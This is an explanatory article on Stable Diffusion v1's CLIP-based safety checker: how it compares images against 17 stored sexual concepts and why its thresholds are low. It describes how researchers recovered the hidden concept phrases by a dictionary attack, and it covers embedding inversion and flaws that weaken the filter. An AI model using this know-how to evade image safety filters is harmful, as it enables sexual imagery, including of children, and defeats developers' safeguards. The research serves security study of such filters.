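# The Stable Diffusion safety checker: how its hidden concepts were recovered and what its design implies

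## What is the Stable Diffusion safety checker?

The Stable Diffusion safety checker is a filter that accompanies the first version of Stable Diffusion, a model that produces pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI released the model to the public in August 2022, together with researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway. The checker compares each finished picture with 17 stored concepts, all of them sexual, and replaces it with a black image if it is close enough to any of them. Some writers call the checker the "safety filter", and Stability AI introduced it as a "Safety Classifier".

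The developers published the checker's code but withheld the words behind its concepts. In October 2022, five outside researchers from ETH Zurich and the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out the algorithm from the code and recovered the hidden words (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*). They also collected examples of disturbing images that the checker lets through and harmless ones that it blocks.

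### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model produces images by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a real image, and a neural network learns to estimate the added noise. To generate an image, the program starts with only random numbers. The network estimates the noise in them, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. These two steps repeat (50 times in the developers' own evaluations) until a picture remains. The user's written description, called the prompt, guides every estimate. A text encoder turns it into numbers, which the network receives along with the noisy image.

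Stable Diffusion saves computation by doing all this on a compressed version of the image. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the model, the compression divides height and width by eight. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 colour values, is reduced to 16,384 numbers, and a decoder converts the result into pixels at the end. Because the starting noise differs between runs, one prompt can produce many different pictures.

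Developers can try to keep such a system from producing sexual images at several points, starting with the training data. A model trained on few explicit images will be worse at making them. Stable Diffusion v1 had little protection at this stage. CompVis warns that the training dataset, LAION-5B, contains adult material, and that the model needs additional safety mechanisms before anyone builds a product on it. The criteria CompVis lists for selecting training images are image size, a predicted beauty score and the likelihood of a watermark, and they don't include sexual content.

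A prompt filter checks the user's description before the image is generated. OpenAI used one in its image generator DALL·E. The filter takes very little computation, but it examines only the text, and an innocent prompt can still produce an explicit picture.

The safety checker works on the finished image and does not use the prompt. Patrick Esser, one of the model's lead developers, merged a change into the release code that runs the check after the decoder has produced the pixels and before the program saves anything. The black image therefore replaces the original in both the individual file and the overview grid.

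Rando and colleagues think curating the training set would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter. They present this as a principle from computer security and did not test it. An output filter is practical, though, because developers can add it to a finished model without retraining anything.

### CLIP, embeddings and cosine similarity

The checker relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One network encodes images and the other encodes text, each as a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings from both networks have the same length, which is 768 in the version the checker uses. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two networks on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

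In each training step, the encoders process a batch of N image-text pairs, and the program computes the similarity of every image to every text, giving an N-by-N table. It then adjusts both networks to raise the values on the diagonal, which compare each image with its own text, and lower all the others. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *CLIP*, describes the task as finding which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts belongs to an image.

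The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For an image embedding *a* and a text embedding *b* it is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. Suppose that embeddings had two numbers instead of 768. A photograph of a dog has the embedding (3, 4), the text "a dog" has (4, 3), and the text "a tax form" has (4, −3). Each of these has length 5. For the photograph and "a dog" the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For the photograph and "a tax form" the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the angle is a right angle. Length makes no difference: doubling the photograph's embedding to (6, 8) doubles the top and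 the bottom of the fraction alike. (The checker's code calls this function "cosine distance", which is misleading, because a higher value means that the image and the text are more alike.)

Real values are much lower than 0.96. The checker's thresholds for its unsafe concepts lie between 0.18 and 0.22, which corresponds to angles of 77 to 80 degrees. A cosine of 0.2 can still indicate a resemblance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.04 above or below zero. CLIP's embeddings are not random directions, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

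Pictures of dogs tend to have captions that mention dogs, so CLIP's encoders learn to give the phrase "a photo of a dog" and actual photos of dogs similar embeddings. Encoding that phrase once and comparing each new image's embedding with the stored vector is then enough to detect dogs, without collecting and labelling pictures of them. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the text embeddings as static classification weights. They serve the same purpose as the weights an ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples.

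The safety checker applies the same idea to sexual terms. Its developers could build it without a labelled collection of explicit images, though they would have needed some images to choose good thresholds. Once they had encoded their terms, the checker no longer needed the text encoder. The code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* has places for CLIP's image encoder and 20 vectors of 768 numbers each. Of these vectors, 17 represent the unsafe concepts. The other 3 represent the special-care concepts, which describe children and make the checker stricter when an image matches one. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from the same version of CLIP to process prompts.

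Standard zero-shot classification, as *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes it, compares an image with a set of labels and picks the label with the highest similarity. A photo is classified as a dog because it is more similar to "dog" than to "cat". This fits how OpenAI trained CLIP, where only the ranking of the right text against the wrong ones mattered. The safety checker has no harmless labels for an image to match, and instead compares the image's similarity to each concept with a fixed threshold. CLIP's training does not supply that threshold, so a person has to choose it.

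OpenAI found that the results of its zero-shot classifiers can also depend on how the labels are worded. In one test, the company gave CLIP labels that included "criminal" and "animal", and CLIP assigned about 32% of the images of people aged 20 or under to one of these derogatory categories. When the company added the label "child", the figure fell to about 9%. A short list of words can thus determine much of what a CLIP classifier does, which is a reason to find out which words are in the checker.

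### Errors and access

A false positive is a harmless image that the checker blocks. Boykis describes a probable case in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*. She wanted a picture of dolphins for a blog post, but the software returned a black square. She never saw the blocked image, so we can only infer from the prompt that it was harmless. A false negative is a prohibited image that the checker lets through. Lowering the thresholds reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and the developers acknowledge in a code comment that a stronger filter may block more benign images.

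Whether an image that passes the checker is a false negative also depends on which standard is applied. CompVis lists both unwanted sexual content and depictions of egregious violence as misuses of Stable Diffusion, but the checker's concepts are only sexual. A gory picture that passes is therefore a false negative under CompVis's policy for the model, but not under the checker's list of concepts.

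White-box access means having a model's code and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone with this access can run the model privately as often as they like and compute its gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. Black-box access only lets someone submit inputs and observe results. Everyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion with its checker had white-box access to both. They also had the concept vectors, but not the words used to produce them.

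### The August 2022 release

The release happened in two stages. On 10 August 2022, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* opened the model to researchers, who could request the weights through Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models. The initial terms limited the weights to research and forbade recipients to pass them on, until *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022) replaced them. The announcement said that over 10,000 beta testers were already creating 1.7 million images a day, and it mentioned no safety filter. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had the code and that the model lacked the filters of DALL·E 2.

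The next day, Friday 19 August, Patrick von Platen (2022) added the checker to the image-generation script. He is a developer of Hugging Face's diffusers library, where the checker's code is public. The public release followed on Monday 22 August. Rando and colleagues recommend staged releases because they let people learn a model's limitations before everyone has it. Researchers had had the model for 12 days by the public release, but the checker had been in the script only for a weekend.

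Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the software package included the checker by default, and that it would remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". The company said users could readily adjust the parameters, and it invited suggestions for improvement. This describes a tool for the user's own comfort, whereas heeding CompVis' warning about adult material requires a safety mechanism that a product can depend on. A user who dislikes nudity can tolerate an occasional miss and can switch the filter off, but a company that offers image generation to children needs to know how often the filter fails.

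People who wanted to suggest improvements had little information about the checker. In the public code, the 17 concept vectors are placeholders filled with ones. The real values come from the weights file, which contains numbers but no words. A note added to Hugging Face's documentation for version 1.4 of the model, *Add safety module functionality to readme*, describes the concepts as "intentionally hidden". In September 2022 the checker also had no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's purpose, data and performance.

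### The model card

The commit history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022) dates the weights to 22 August and the model card to 25 November, after Rando and colleagues had published their study. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* follows Hugging Face's standard template, much of which is not filled in. The phrase "More information needed" appears 27 times, in place of the general description, developer, licence, training data, test data, metrics, results and contact address.

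The completed parts of the model card are brief. CompVis gives the model type as image identification, names CLIP as the parent model, and states that the checker can identify images that are "NSFW" (not safe for work, the usual internet label for sexual material). Most of the passage on bias is quoted from OpenAI's card for CLIP, which reports significant disparities by race and gender when CLIP sorts pictures of people into crime-related and animal categories. Because those findings concern CLIP with other labels, they are reason to suspect that the checker treats groups of people unequally, but they do not measure whether it does.

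In the model card, CompVis advises against using the checker with transformers, Hugging Face's general library for neural networks, and recommends diffusers instead, but the card's sample code imports the checker from transformers. The card doesn't list the 17 concepts or give any thresholds or error rate, and it doesn't mention the special-care concepts.

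## How does the checker decide that an image is unsafe?

The model card leaves out the decision rule, but the published code contains it in full. For each stored concept, the program subtracts a fixed threshold from the picture's similarity to that concept. If the result is above zero for any unsafe concept, the program turns the picture black.

### From pixels to an embedding

Stable Diffusion v1 normally produces 512 by 512 pixel images, which are too large for CLIP's image encoder, so a preprocessor first shrinks them to 224 by 224. It then normalises the red, green and blue values separately by subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. Rando and colleagues explain that this gives the pixel values a mean and variance similar to those of CLIP's training images.

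The encoder, ViT-L/14, is a large vision transformer that divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It processes all 256 patches (16 rows of 16) together, so its result for one patch can depend on all the others. It then summarizes the whole image in 1,024 numbers. A final step, called the projection, multiplies this summary by a fixed matrix to produce the 768 numbers of the embedding.

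The encoder accounts for nearly all of the checker's size. The weights file from CompVis is 1.22 gigabytes, and the 20 concept vectors take up about 61 kilobytes of it. As of November 2025, CompVis had not changed the file, including its vectors and thresholds, since uploading it in August 2022.

### The decision rule

The program scales the image embedding and the stored vectors to length 1. Their dot products are then equal to their cosine similarities.

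The checker first compares the image with three special-care concepts, each of which has its own threshold. If the image's similarity to at least one of these concepts exceeds that concept's threshold, the checker sets a variable called "adjustment" to 0.01. Otherwise the adjustment stays at 0.

The program then turns to the 17 unsafe concepts. Let *sᵢ* be the picture's similarity to unsafe concept *i*, *tᵢ* that concept's threshold, and *a* the adjustment. The checker blocks the picture if, for at least one *i* from 1 to 17,

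$$\operatorname{round}(s_i - t_i + a,\; 3) > 0, \qquad a = \begin{cases} 0.01 & \text{after a special-care match} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where "round" means rounding to three decimals. Adding 0.01 to the score has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. A special-care match does nothing else, so an ordinary picture of a child passes unless it is also close to an unsafe concept.

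Rando and colleagues list the thresholds to two decimal places. For each threshold, the table shows how many concepts have it and the corresponding angle between picture and concept.

| Threshold | Angle | Unsafe concepts | Special-care concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 79.6° | 1 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 79.0° | 9 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 78.5° | 1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 77.9° | 5 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 77.3° | 1 | 1 |

The checker tests each concept separately and does not combine the scores. It judges an image unsafe if the image slightly exceeds one of the 17 thresholds, even if it is far below the other 16. An image slightly below all 17 passes.

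The program blocks a picture by setting all its pixel values to zero, which turns it black. Other pictures from the same run are unaffected. The program calculates a score for every concept but returns only the images and a yes-or-no verdict for each picture. The user also sees a general warning that suggests trying another prompt or another seed (the number that determines the starting noise). Boykis therefore couldn't tell from the output which concept her dolphins had matched.

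### A worked example

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.184 to an unsafe concept with a threshold of 0.19, and its similarities to the other 16 concepts are well below their thresholds. Its score for the first concept is 0.184 − 0.190 = −0.006, so the picture passes.

Now suppose the picture also has a similarity of 0.215 to a special-care concept with a threshold of 0.200. The score for that concept is 0.215 − 0.200 = 0.015. Because this is above zero, the checker sets the adjustment to 0.01. The score for the unsafe concept is now 0.184 − 0.190 + 0.010 = 0.004, which is also above zero, so the checker blocks the picture.

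An adjustment of 0.01 is large compared with the scores of real pictures. In a Hugging Face log of two pictures that passed, the scores for unsafe concepts ranged from −0.098 to −0.033 for one picture and from −0.084 to −0.023 for the other. Neither picture matched a special-care concept. A match would have moved the first picture nearly a third of the way to being flagged and the second more than two fifths of the way, so both would still have passed.

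### Details that only the code shows

Like the function name "cosine_distance", the name "concept_embeds_weights" is misleading. It refers to the thresholds, which the program subtracts and never uses as weights.

Because of the rounding, a picture has to exceed a threshold by about 0.0005 to be blocked. A score of 0.0004, for example, rounds to 0.000, which is not greater than zero, so the picture passes. This margin is a twentieth of the special-care adjustment and will rarely change a verdict, but versions of the checker can disagree because some don't round. A copy of the file on Hugging Face contains a second version of the procedure for ONNX, a format that lets different programs run the same model. The developers disabled the rounding in that version, so it would block the picture with a score of 0.0004. Bumblebee, a library for the programming language Elixir, includes a translation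 of Hugging Face's checker that doesn't round either.

The special-care concepts also affect one another. The program checks them in sequence, and after one match it adds the 0.01 adjustment to the scores of the remaining special-care concepts too, so they need 0.01 less similarity to match. For example, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 to a special-care concept whose threshold is 0.20 matches that concept only if it has already matched an earlier one. The order of the three concepts can therefore change which matches the program records. It can't change whether the checker blocks the picture, because the first match always has to exceed its full threshold and later matches don't increase the adjustment.

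A more serious problem arises when developers make the filter stricter. According to a comment in the code, they can do this by increasing the starting value of the adjustment, which is 0. But a special-care match sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to the starting value. With a starting value of 0.03, the checker lowers the thresholds by 0.03 for most pictures but by only 0.01 for those that match a special-care concept. This makes it more lenient with pictures of children than with other pictures, although the special-care concepts are meant to make it stricter with them. Adding 0.01 to the starting value would avoid this.

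The ONNX version contains the same advice, but there the starting value affects only the special-care test. Raising it lowers the thresholds for the unsafe concepts by at most 0.01, no matter how high a developer sets it.

### The pseudocode in the 2022 study

Rando and colleagues correctly state in their main text that a match with a special-care concept lowers the thresholds, but the pseudocode in their Appendix C appears to reverse the two cases. It sets the adjustment to 0 after a match and to 0.01 otherwise. A program written from this pseudocode could allow the picture in the worked example if it resembles a child and block it if it doesn't.

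The pseudocode differs from the code in other ways. It sets the adjustment again for each special-care concept, so only the last of the three would count. It also uses one variable name for the thresholds of both groups and leaves out the rounding. These are probably slips in the write-up, and they don't affect the recovery of the hidden words, which doesn't use the adjustment. The code is a more reliable guide for rebuilding the checker.

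### Caps on a sphere

An embedding of length 1 is a point on the surface of a sphere, here in 768 dimensions. Each of the 17 unsafe concepts is a fixed point on that sphere, surrounded by a cap that contains every point within a certain angle of it. The checker blocks any picture whose embedding falls in at least one cap. For a threshold of 0.19, the angle is about 79 degrees. If the concept were at the North Pole of a globe, its cap would reach down to 11 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Ho Chi Minh City. A special-care match widens each cap by about 0.6 degrees.

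A cap of this angle would cover about 40% of a globe, but it covers only about one part in 20 million of the sphere in 768 dimensions, where random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Lowering the threshold from 0.19 to 0.18 makes the cap between four and five times as large in 768 dimensions, but would barely enlarge it on a globe. CLIP does not spread its embeddings evenly over the sphere, so these proportions do not give the share of pictures blocked.

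### Why the similarities are so low

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how unevenly CLIP places its embeddings, using 5,000 captioned photographs from MSCOCO, a standard research collection. The average similarity was 0.47 between two photographs and 0.51 between two captions. Photographs therefore cluster together on the sphere, and so do captions. The centres of the two clusters were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. Liang and colleagues called this separation the modality gap, where a modality is a type of data such as image or text.

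These figures give an estimate of how similar CLIP finds a photograph and a randomly chosen caption. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between the two centres equals the average similarity among photographs plus the average similarity among captions, minus twice the average similarity *m* between photographs and captions:

$$0.82^2 \approx 0.47 + 0.51 - 2m, \qquad m \approx 0.15$$

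This assumes that all three measurements come from the same version of CLIP.

A photograph's similarity to its own caption is only slightly higher, averaging about 0.30 for the same collection according to *Modest-Align* (2025). By CLIP's measure, two unrelated photographs are usually more alike than a photograph and an accurate description of it. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced a method for grading image captions with CLIP, compensates for the low image-caption similarities by multiplying each one by 2.5 to stretch the results over the range from 0 to 1. In a footnote quoted by *Faster Diffusion* (2023), it reports no negative similarities and values generally between about 0 and about 0.4.

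The safety checker's version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, gives even lower values. *DataComp* (2023), a study of training data for such models, used it to calculate the average similarity between images and their own captions in four large collections. The averages were 0.198, 0.240, 0.268 and 0.273. The checker's thresholds of 0.18 to 0.22 are thus close to the similarity between an ordinary web image and its caption. A threshold of 0.5 would probably block no images.

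CLIP's training explains why matching pairs don't need a high similarity. To calculate how likely each text is to belong to an image, the training program divides the similarities by a number called the temperature and applies the exponential function. It then divides each result by the total for all texts. For an image with similarity *sⱼ* to text *j*, the probability of the correct text *c* is

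$$P = \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature. CLIP's final temperature is 0.01, which magnifies small differences enormously. Suppose that an image has a similarity of 0.25 to its own text and 0.10 to each of the 32,767 other texts in a training batch. The formula gives the correct text a probability of 99%. Raising its similarity from 0.25 to 0.9 would improve the result by less than one percentage point, so training exerts little pressure in that direction.

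The formula also shows why training doesn't produce a threshold. If every similarity rose by 0.1, the numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor, so the probability would stay the same.

### What causes the gap

Researchers agree that the gap exists but disagree about its cause. Liang and colleagues give a three-part explanation. First, an untrained neural network already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. Second, the cone's position depends on the random numbers the network starts with, so CLIP's two encoders begin in different places. Liang and colleagues started one network 25 times with different random numbers and got 25 distinct cones. Third, training preserves the separation. Shifting a trained CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other raised the training error.

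Later experiments cast doubt on the importance of these starting positions. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two encoders with identical designs and starting weights, and gave both pictures of handwritten digits, so there was no initial gap and no difference in data type. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings still separated almost immediately. Mager and colleagues explain that training also rewards low similarity between mismatched pairs, which two independent encoders can achieve by moving their embeddings apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports a gap after removing the supposed causes, and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap", after the training method.

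The digit experiment used a very small model, and other explanations are still possible. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several, including too little training, mismatched pairs in the data, and an imbalance in information between images and captions. Still, the experiment shows that a gap can form without different starting points, and CLIP finished training at a temperature of 0.01.

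If this account is right, the low similarities result from how OpenAI trained CLIP, and the checker's developers could not have avoided them by wording their concepts better. Mager and colleagues narrowed the gap by changing the training method, and their version of CLIP also classified images more accurately. A checker built on a retrained encoder would need new concept vectors and new thresholds.

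### Setting the thresholds

Because of the gap, the developers had to choose thresholds within a narrow range, and the highest and lowest differ by only 0.04. Both pictures in the log passed, but their similarities to the unsafe concepts were between about 0.08 and 0.20, so slightly lower thresholds would start to block pictures like them. With so little room, the checker is likely to block some safe images and pass some unsafe ones.

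A comment in Bumblebee's port of Hugging Face's checker describes the values as a "hand-engineered threshold for each concept". Neither the original code nor the model card explains how the developers chose them. Thresholds can reasonably differ between concepts, because some phrases are more similar than others to pictures in general and so need a higher threshold. But nine of the 17 unsafe concepts have the same value, 0.19, which suggests fairly coarse tuning.

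The thresholds are valid only for this version of CLIP. *DataComp* repeated its measurements with a smaller version, ViT-B/32, and the four averages were higher by 0.04 to 0.06. These increases are about as large as the gap between the checker's lowest and highest thresholds, or larger. A developer who switched to the smaller encoder, recomputed the concept vectors and kept the old thresholds would unintentionally make the filter much stricter.

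### LAION's detector is a different system

People often confuse the safety checker with a detector from LAION, the non-profit organisation that assembled Stable Diffusion's training data. Both systems use a ViT-L/14 image embedding to detect sexual images. The detector's online repository also contains a list of the checker's concepts, which has probably added to the confusion. Rando and colleagues learned of this list only after publishing their study. *Hyperbolic Safety Aware Vision Language* (Poppi, 2025) calls LAION's system "CLIP-Classifier" and Stable Diffusion's "CLIP-Distance".

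LAION's detector is a small neural network trained on examples. Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP-based-NSFW-Detector*, describes its output as a single value between 0 and 1, where 1 means NSFW. NVIDIA includes the detector in its software for preparing datasets, and *nemo_curator.models.nsfw* lists the layers. The 768 numbers of the embedding pass through layers of 64, 512 and 256 units before the final value, which takes about 214,000 learned numbers in total. In place of these layers, the safety checker has only 20 vectors taken directly from CLIP's text encoder and 20 thresholds.

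*LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes how LAION collected its training examples. LAION searched an earlier dataset for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of keywords in five categories, two harmless and three sexual, and added pictures from two art collections. This produced more than 682,000 images, about 40% of them in the sexual categories. LAION used the same comparison between words and images as the safety checker, but only to find training material. Because a keyword search can return wrong images, Schuhmann warns that the training set is not fully checked by hand and is unsuitable for testing.

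The modality gap doesn't affect the trained detector, because the network learns from image embeddings alone and never compares an image with a text. It learns from both harmless and unsafe images, so it can draw a boundary of almost any shape between them, whereas the checker is limited to its 17 caps. According to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), LAION reported that the detector was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled images. This figure doesn't apply to the safety checker, for which the developers published no error rate.

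The checker is easier to change and inspect than LAION's detector. A developer can make the checker cover a new subject by encoding a phrase and choosing a threshold, but would have to retrain the detector on new examples. The checker's internal scores also show which concept caused a block, while the detector gives only one overall value.

Someone still has to choose a cut-off for the detector. NVIDIA sets a default of 0.5 in its *NSFW Filter* and advises looking at a sample of scores before choosing a value, while Poppi uses 0.7. These cut-offs apply to a scale from safe to unsafe, so they are not comparable to CLIP's cosine similarities between a picture and a phrase, which are normally far below 0.7.

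## How were the hidden concepts recovered?

The checker's 20 concept vectors come directly from CLIP's text encoder, so anyone can test a guess at a hidden phrase by encoding it and comparing the result with the stored vectors. A correct guess has a cosine similarity of 1 with one of them, because the same phrase always produces the same embedding. Rando and colleagues tested more than 10,000 words this way. Security researchers call this a dictionary attack, a term from password cracking, where an attacker tries a list of likely passwords.

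### Clues in the public code

For the attack to work, Rando and colleagues needed to know what kind of input had produced the vectors. Hugging Face's code for the checker contains a strong hint that it was text. The function that computes the similarities takes inputs named "image_embeds" and "text_embeds", and the program supplies the stored concepts as the second. There is another hint in Hugging Face's note on version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which mentions the embedding space of CLIP's text model right after explaining that the developers hid the concepts "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". If the developers had made the vectors from example pictures instead, the modality gap would have kept every word's similarity to them far below 1.

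The attack also required the right version of CLIP, because each version gives the same word a different embedding. The checker's vectors contain 768 numbers, which is consistent with ViT-L/14 but ruled out the smaller ViT-B/32, which produces 512. The checker had no model card at the time, so Rando and colleagues searched the development history of diffusers and found the encoder's name in unmerged commits (proposed changes that had not been added to the library). The first similarity of 1 confirmed the encoder as well as the word, because no word would have matched with the wrong encoder.

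Finally, Rando and colleagues needed words to try. They guessed that the developers had used short English phrases, and they joined five public lists:

- the 10,000 most common English words
- two lists of offensive words
- a list of body parts
- the names of all Reddit forums with more than 50,000 users

Forum names probably helped because they include internet slang and abbreviations that are rare in ordinary English.

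### The search

The program encoded every entry on the lists and calculated its similarity to each stored vector. This took about a minute on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processor, which Rando and colleagues say most cloud providers rent out for less than a dollar.

The word list contained only single words, so no entry could exactly match a two-word phrase. For each vector without an exact match, the program recorded the ten most similar words, and the researchers used these to guide a search by hand. One vector, for example, was close to both "explicit" and "content". The researchers tried the two words together, and "explicit content" matched exactly.

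This method recovered all 13 unsafe concepts that consist of a single word or label. The other four unsafe concepts and all three special-care concepts are two-word phrases. Rando and colleagues found four of these seven exactly and came close to the other three.

A more systematic search would probably have found those three as well. Each missing phrase combines a word from the researchers' best guess with a very common word. A program could pair each of the ten best single words for a vector with all 10,000 common words, in both orders. That makes 200,000 phrases, which would take about 20 minutes to test at the speed of the first search. Testing all 100 million pairs of common words would take the same processor about a week.

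### Comparison with passwords

Rando and colleagues compare the stored embeddings to hashes. A website normally stores a hash of a user's password, which is a fixed-length string calculated from the password, instead of the password itself. When the user logs in, the site hashes what they type and checks whether the result matches the stored hash. With a good cryptographic hash function, changing one letter of the password changes about half the bits of the hash, so an attacker who has all but one letter right learns only that the guess is wrong.

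Unlike a cryptographic hash, CLIP is designed to give similar inputs similar embeddings. An attacker can therefore use the similarity score to see whether a guess is close and then improve it. With a hashed two-word password, guessing only "explicit" would have helped no more than guessing "tractor".

Simple hashes are fast to compute, which is a disadvantage for the defender. A modern graphics processor can compute billions of them per second, whereas in the 2022 search a graphics processor encoded at most a few hundred words per second with CLIP. An attacker could therefore test all 100 million pairs of common words against a simple hash in under a second, without any clues about which words to try. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that even if CLIP were a cryptographic hash function, the concepts would be easy to recover because they have low entropy, meaning there are few plausible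 possibilities.

The checker's developers could not protect its concepts by choosing them at random, as users can with passwords. Twelve random letters and digits allow about 3 × 10²¹ combinations, which would take some 10,000 years to try at ten billion guesses per second. But a concept has to describe what the filter detects, so someone who has seen a few blocked pictures can guess the subject.

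### The concepts

Rando and colleagues matched 15 of the 17 unsafe concepts and two of the three special-care concepts exactly. Their best guesses for the remaining three had similarities of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. The table groups the concepts by subject and uses the corrected phrases.

| Group | Concepts | Matched exactly | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity in general | 2 | 2 | everyday words such as "nude" |
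| Sex | 3 | 3 | general words such as "sexual", and one vulgar word |
| Labels for adult material | 5 | 5 | terms such as "18+" and "uncensored" |
| Parts of the body | 6 | 5 | anatomical and slang terms |
| Nudity of children | 1 | 0 | one two-word phrase |
| Special care | 3 | 2 | descriptions of children, such as "young child" |

None of the concepts concerns violence. Boykis, who has worked in content moderation, says such lists can be "miles long" and that 17 entries are only a start.

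Several concepts on the list also overlap, so it covers less than its length suggests. Two of the terms for body parts are identical except that one begins with "visible", and their stored vectors have a similarity of 0.95. A picture close to one will usually be close to the other, so the second adds little to what the checker can detect.

Unlike the other concepts, the five labels don't describe anything in a picture. People attach "uncensored" to pictures, and it could apply to many subjects. CLIP can connect such a label with images only because the two appeared together on web pages in its training data. The developers were therefore relying partly on how people label pictures online.

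### LAION's list

The repository of LAION's detector has a list of concepts in a plain-text settings file, which Rando and colleagues learned of only after publishing. The repository's front page, where Schuhmann introduces the detector, doesn't mention the file or Stable Diffusion, and the file doesn't explain how the concepts are used. When a user asked on the diffusers page what the original concepts were, the developers who replied did not mention LAION's list.

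The list confirmed the exact matches. This was useful as an independent check, although a similarity of 1 is strong evidence by itself. It also supplied the three missing phrases, which anyone can verify by encoding them. The similarities of the three guesses were nearly equal, but the guesses were not equally good:

- For one special-care concept, the best guess was "small girl", with a similarity of 0.94. The actual phrase is "little girl", which means almost the same.
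- For one of the body-part concepts, the best guess had a similarity of 0.95. It was a single word that had already matched another concept exactly, so it could only have been right if the developers had stored the same word twice. The missing word was "visible".
- For the last unsafe concept, the best guess was "naked person", with a similarity of 0.93. The actual phrase is about a child.

The last error misrepresents how the checker works. One of the 17 unsafe concepts is about children, and a match with it is enough to block a picture. With "naked person" in its place, no unsafe concept would mention children, and the checker would take them into account only through the special-care concepts, which block nothing by themselves.

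A guess can have a similarity of 0.93 and still miss the most important word in a phrase. CLIP gave "small girl" and "naked person" almost the same score, although one error is trivial and the other is serious. This is partly because even unrelated texts have fairly high similarities (0.51 on average for the captions that Liang and colleagues measured). A score of 0.93 therefore shows that a guess is close, not that it is 93% right, and only a score of 1 shows that it is correct.

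The checker uses only three of the five special concepts in LAION's file, and the difference remains unexplained. The checker's developers may have dropped two, or LAION may have added two later. Rando and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to the field being new and somewhat fragmented.

### The general argument

The attack did not depend on a mistake particular to this filter. The same reasoning applies to any filter that meets four conditions:

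1. The filter compares new inputs with stored embeddings of phrases, so the user's copy must contain those embeddings in a usable form.
2. The encoder that produced them is public, so anyone can encode a phrase in the same way.
3. There are few plausible phrases, so an attacker can try most of them.
4. Two different phrases almost never have the same embedding, so an exact match identifies the phrase.

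If all four hold, an attacker can recover the phrases. Rando and colleagues rely on the last condition without discussing it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues state it explicitly in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). They say collisions are rare enough to ignore, so an attacker can be sure of the text when the similarity is exactly 1. There are trivial exceptions. For example, CLIP converts text to lower case before encoding it, so the attack can't show whether the developers typed "NSFW" or "nsfw".

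A designer who wants to keep the phrases secret has to break at least one of these conditions.

A company that runs the filter on its own servers can keep the concept vectors hidden from users, but software that people download and run themselves has to include them. Scrambling the vectors doesn't help either. A designer could apply the same secret rotation to the concept vectors and every image embedding, and the checker would still work because the angles between them wouldn't change. But the program would have to contain the rotation to apply it to new pictures, so a user could read it and reverse it.

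Stable Diffusion processes prompts with the text encoder from the same version of CLIP that the checker uses, so everyone who downloaded the model already had what they needed for the attack. The developers could have trained a separate pair of encoders for the checker and published only the image encoder. That would have been a large project and would have given only partial protection, because users could still run pictures of known subjects through the checker and see which stored vectors they resembled.

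If the concepts were longer phrases, such as ten-word descriptions, there would be far too many possible wordings to try them all. An attacker would need a method that reconstructs a text from its embedding without a list of candidates. Researchers call this embedding inversion and have made considerable progress on it since 2022.

### Reconstructing longer texts

Morris and colleagues developed Vec2Text, which uses one language model trained to guess a text from its embedding and a second trained to correct the guess. The program encodes the first guess, then gives the second model the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The second model writes a better version. The program repeats this up to 50 times, and the most successful variant keeps several candidates in each round. The program only needs to submit texts to the encoder and receive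 their embeddings, so it can work without the encoder's weights.

Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long from their embeddings by GTR-base, a public encoder. With a commercial encoder from OpenAI, it recovered 61% of texts of up to 32 tokens and 8% of texts of up to 128 tokens. Morris and colleagues also tried it on clinical notes into which other researchers had inserted invented patient names, and it recovered 89% of the full names.

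The experiments also confirm that a high similarity can be misleading. With GTR-base, the first guesses had an average similarity of 0.91 to the target, but none was exactly right. One round of correction raised the average to 0.96, and still none was exactly right. In one mostly correct reconstruction of a clinical note, the surname "Arntson" became "Arpson".

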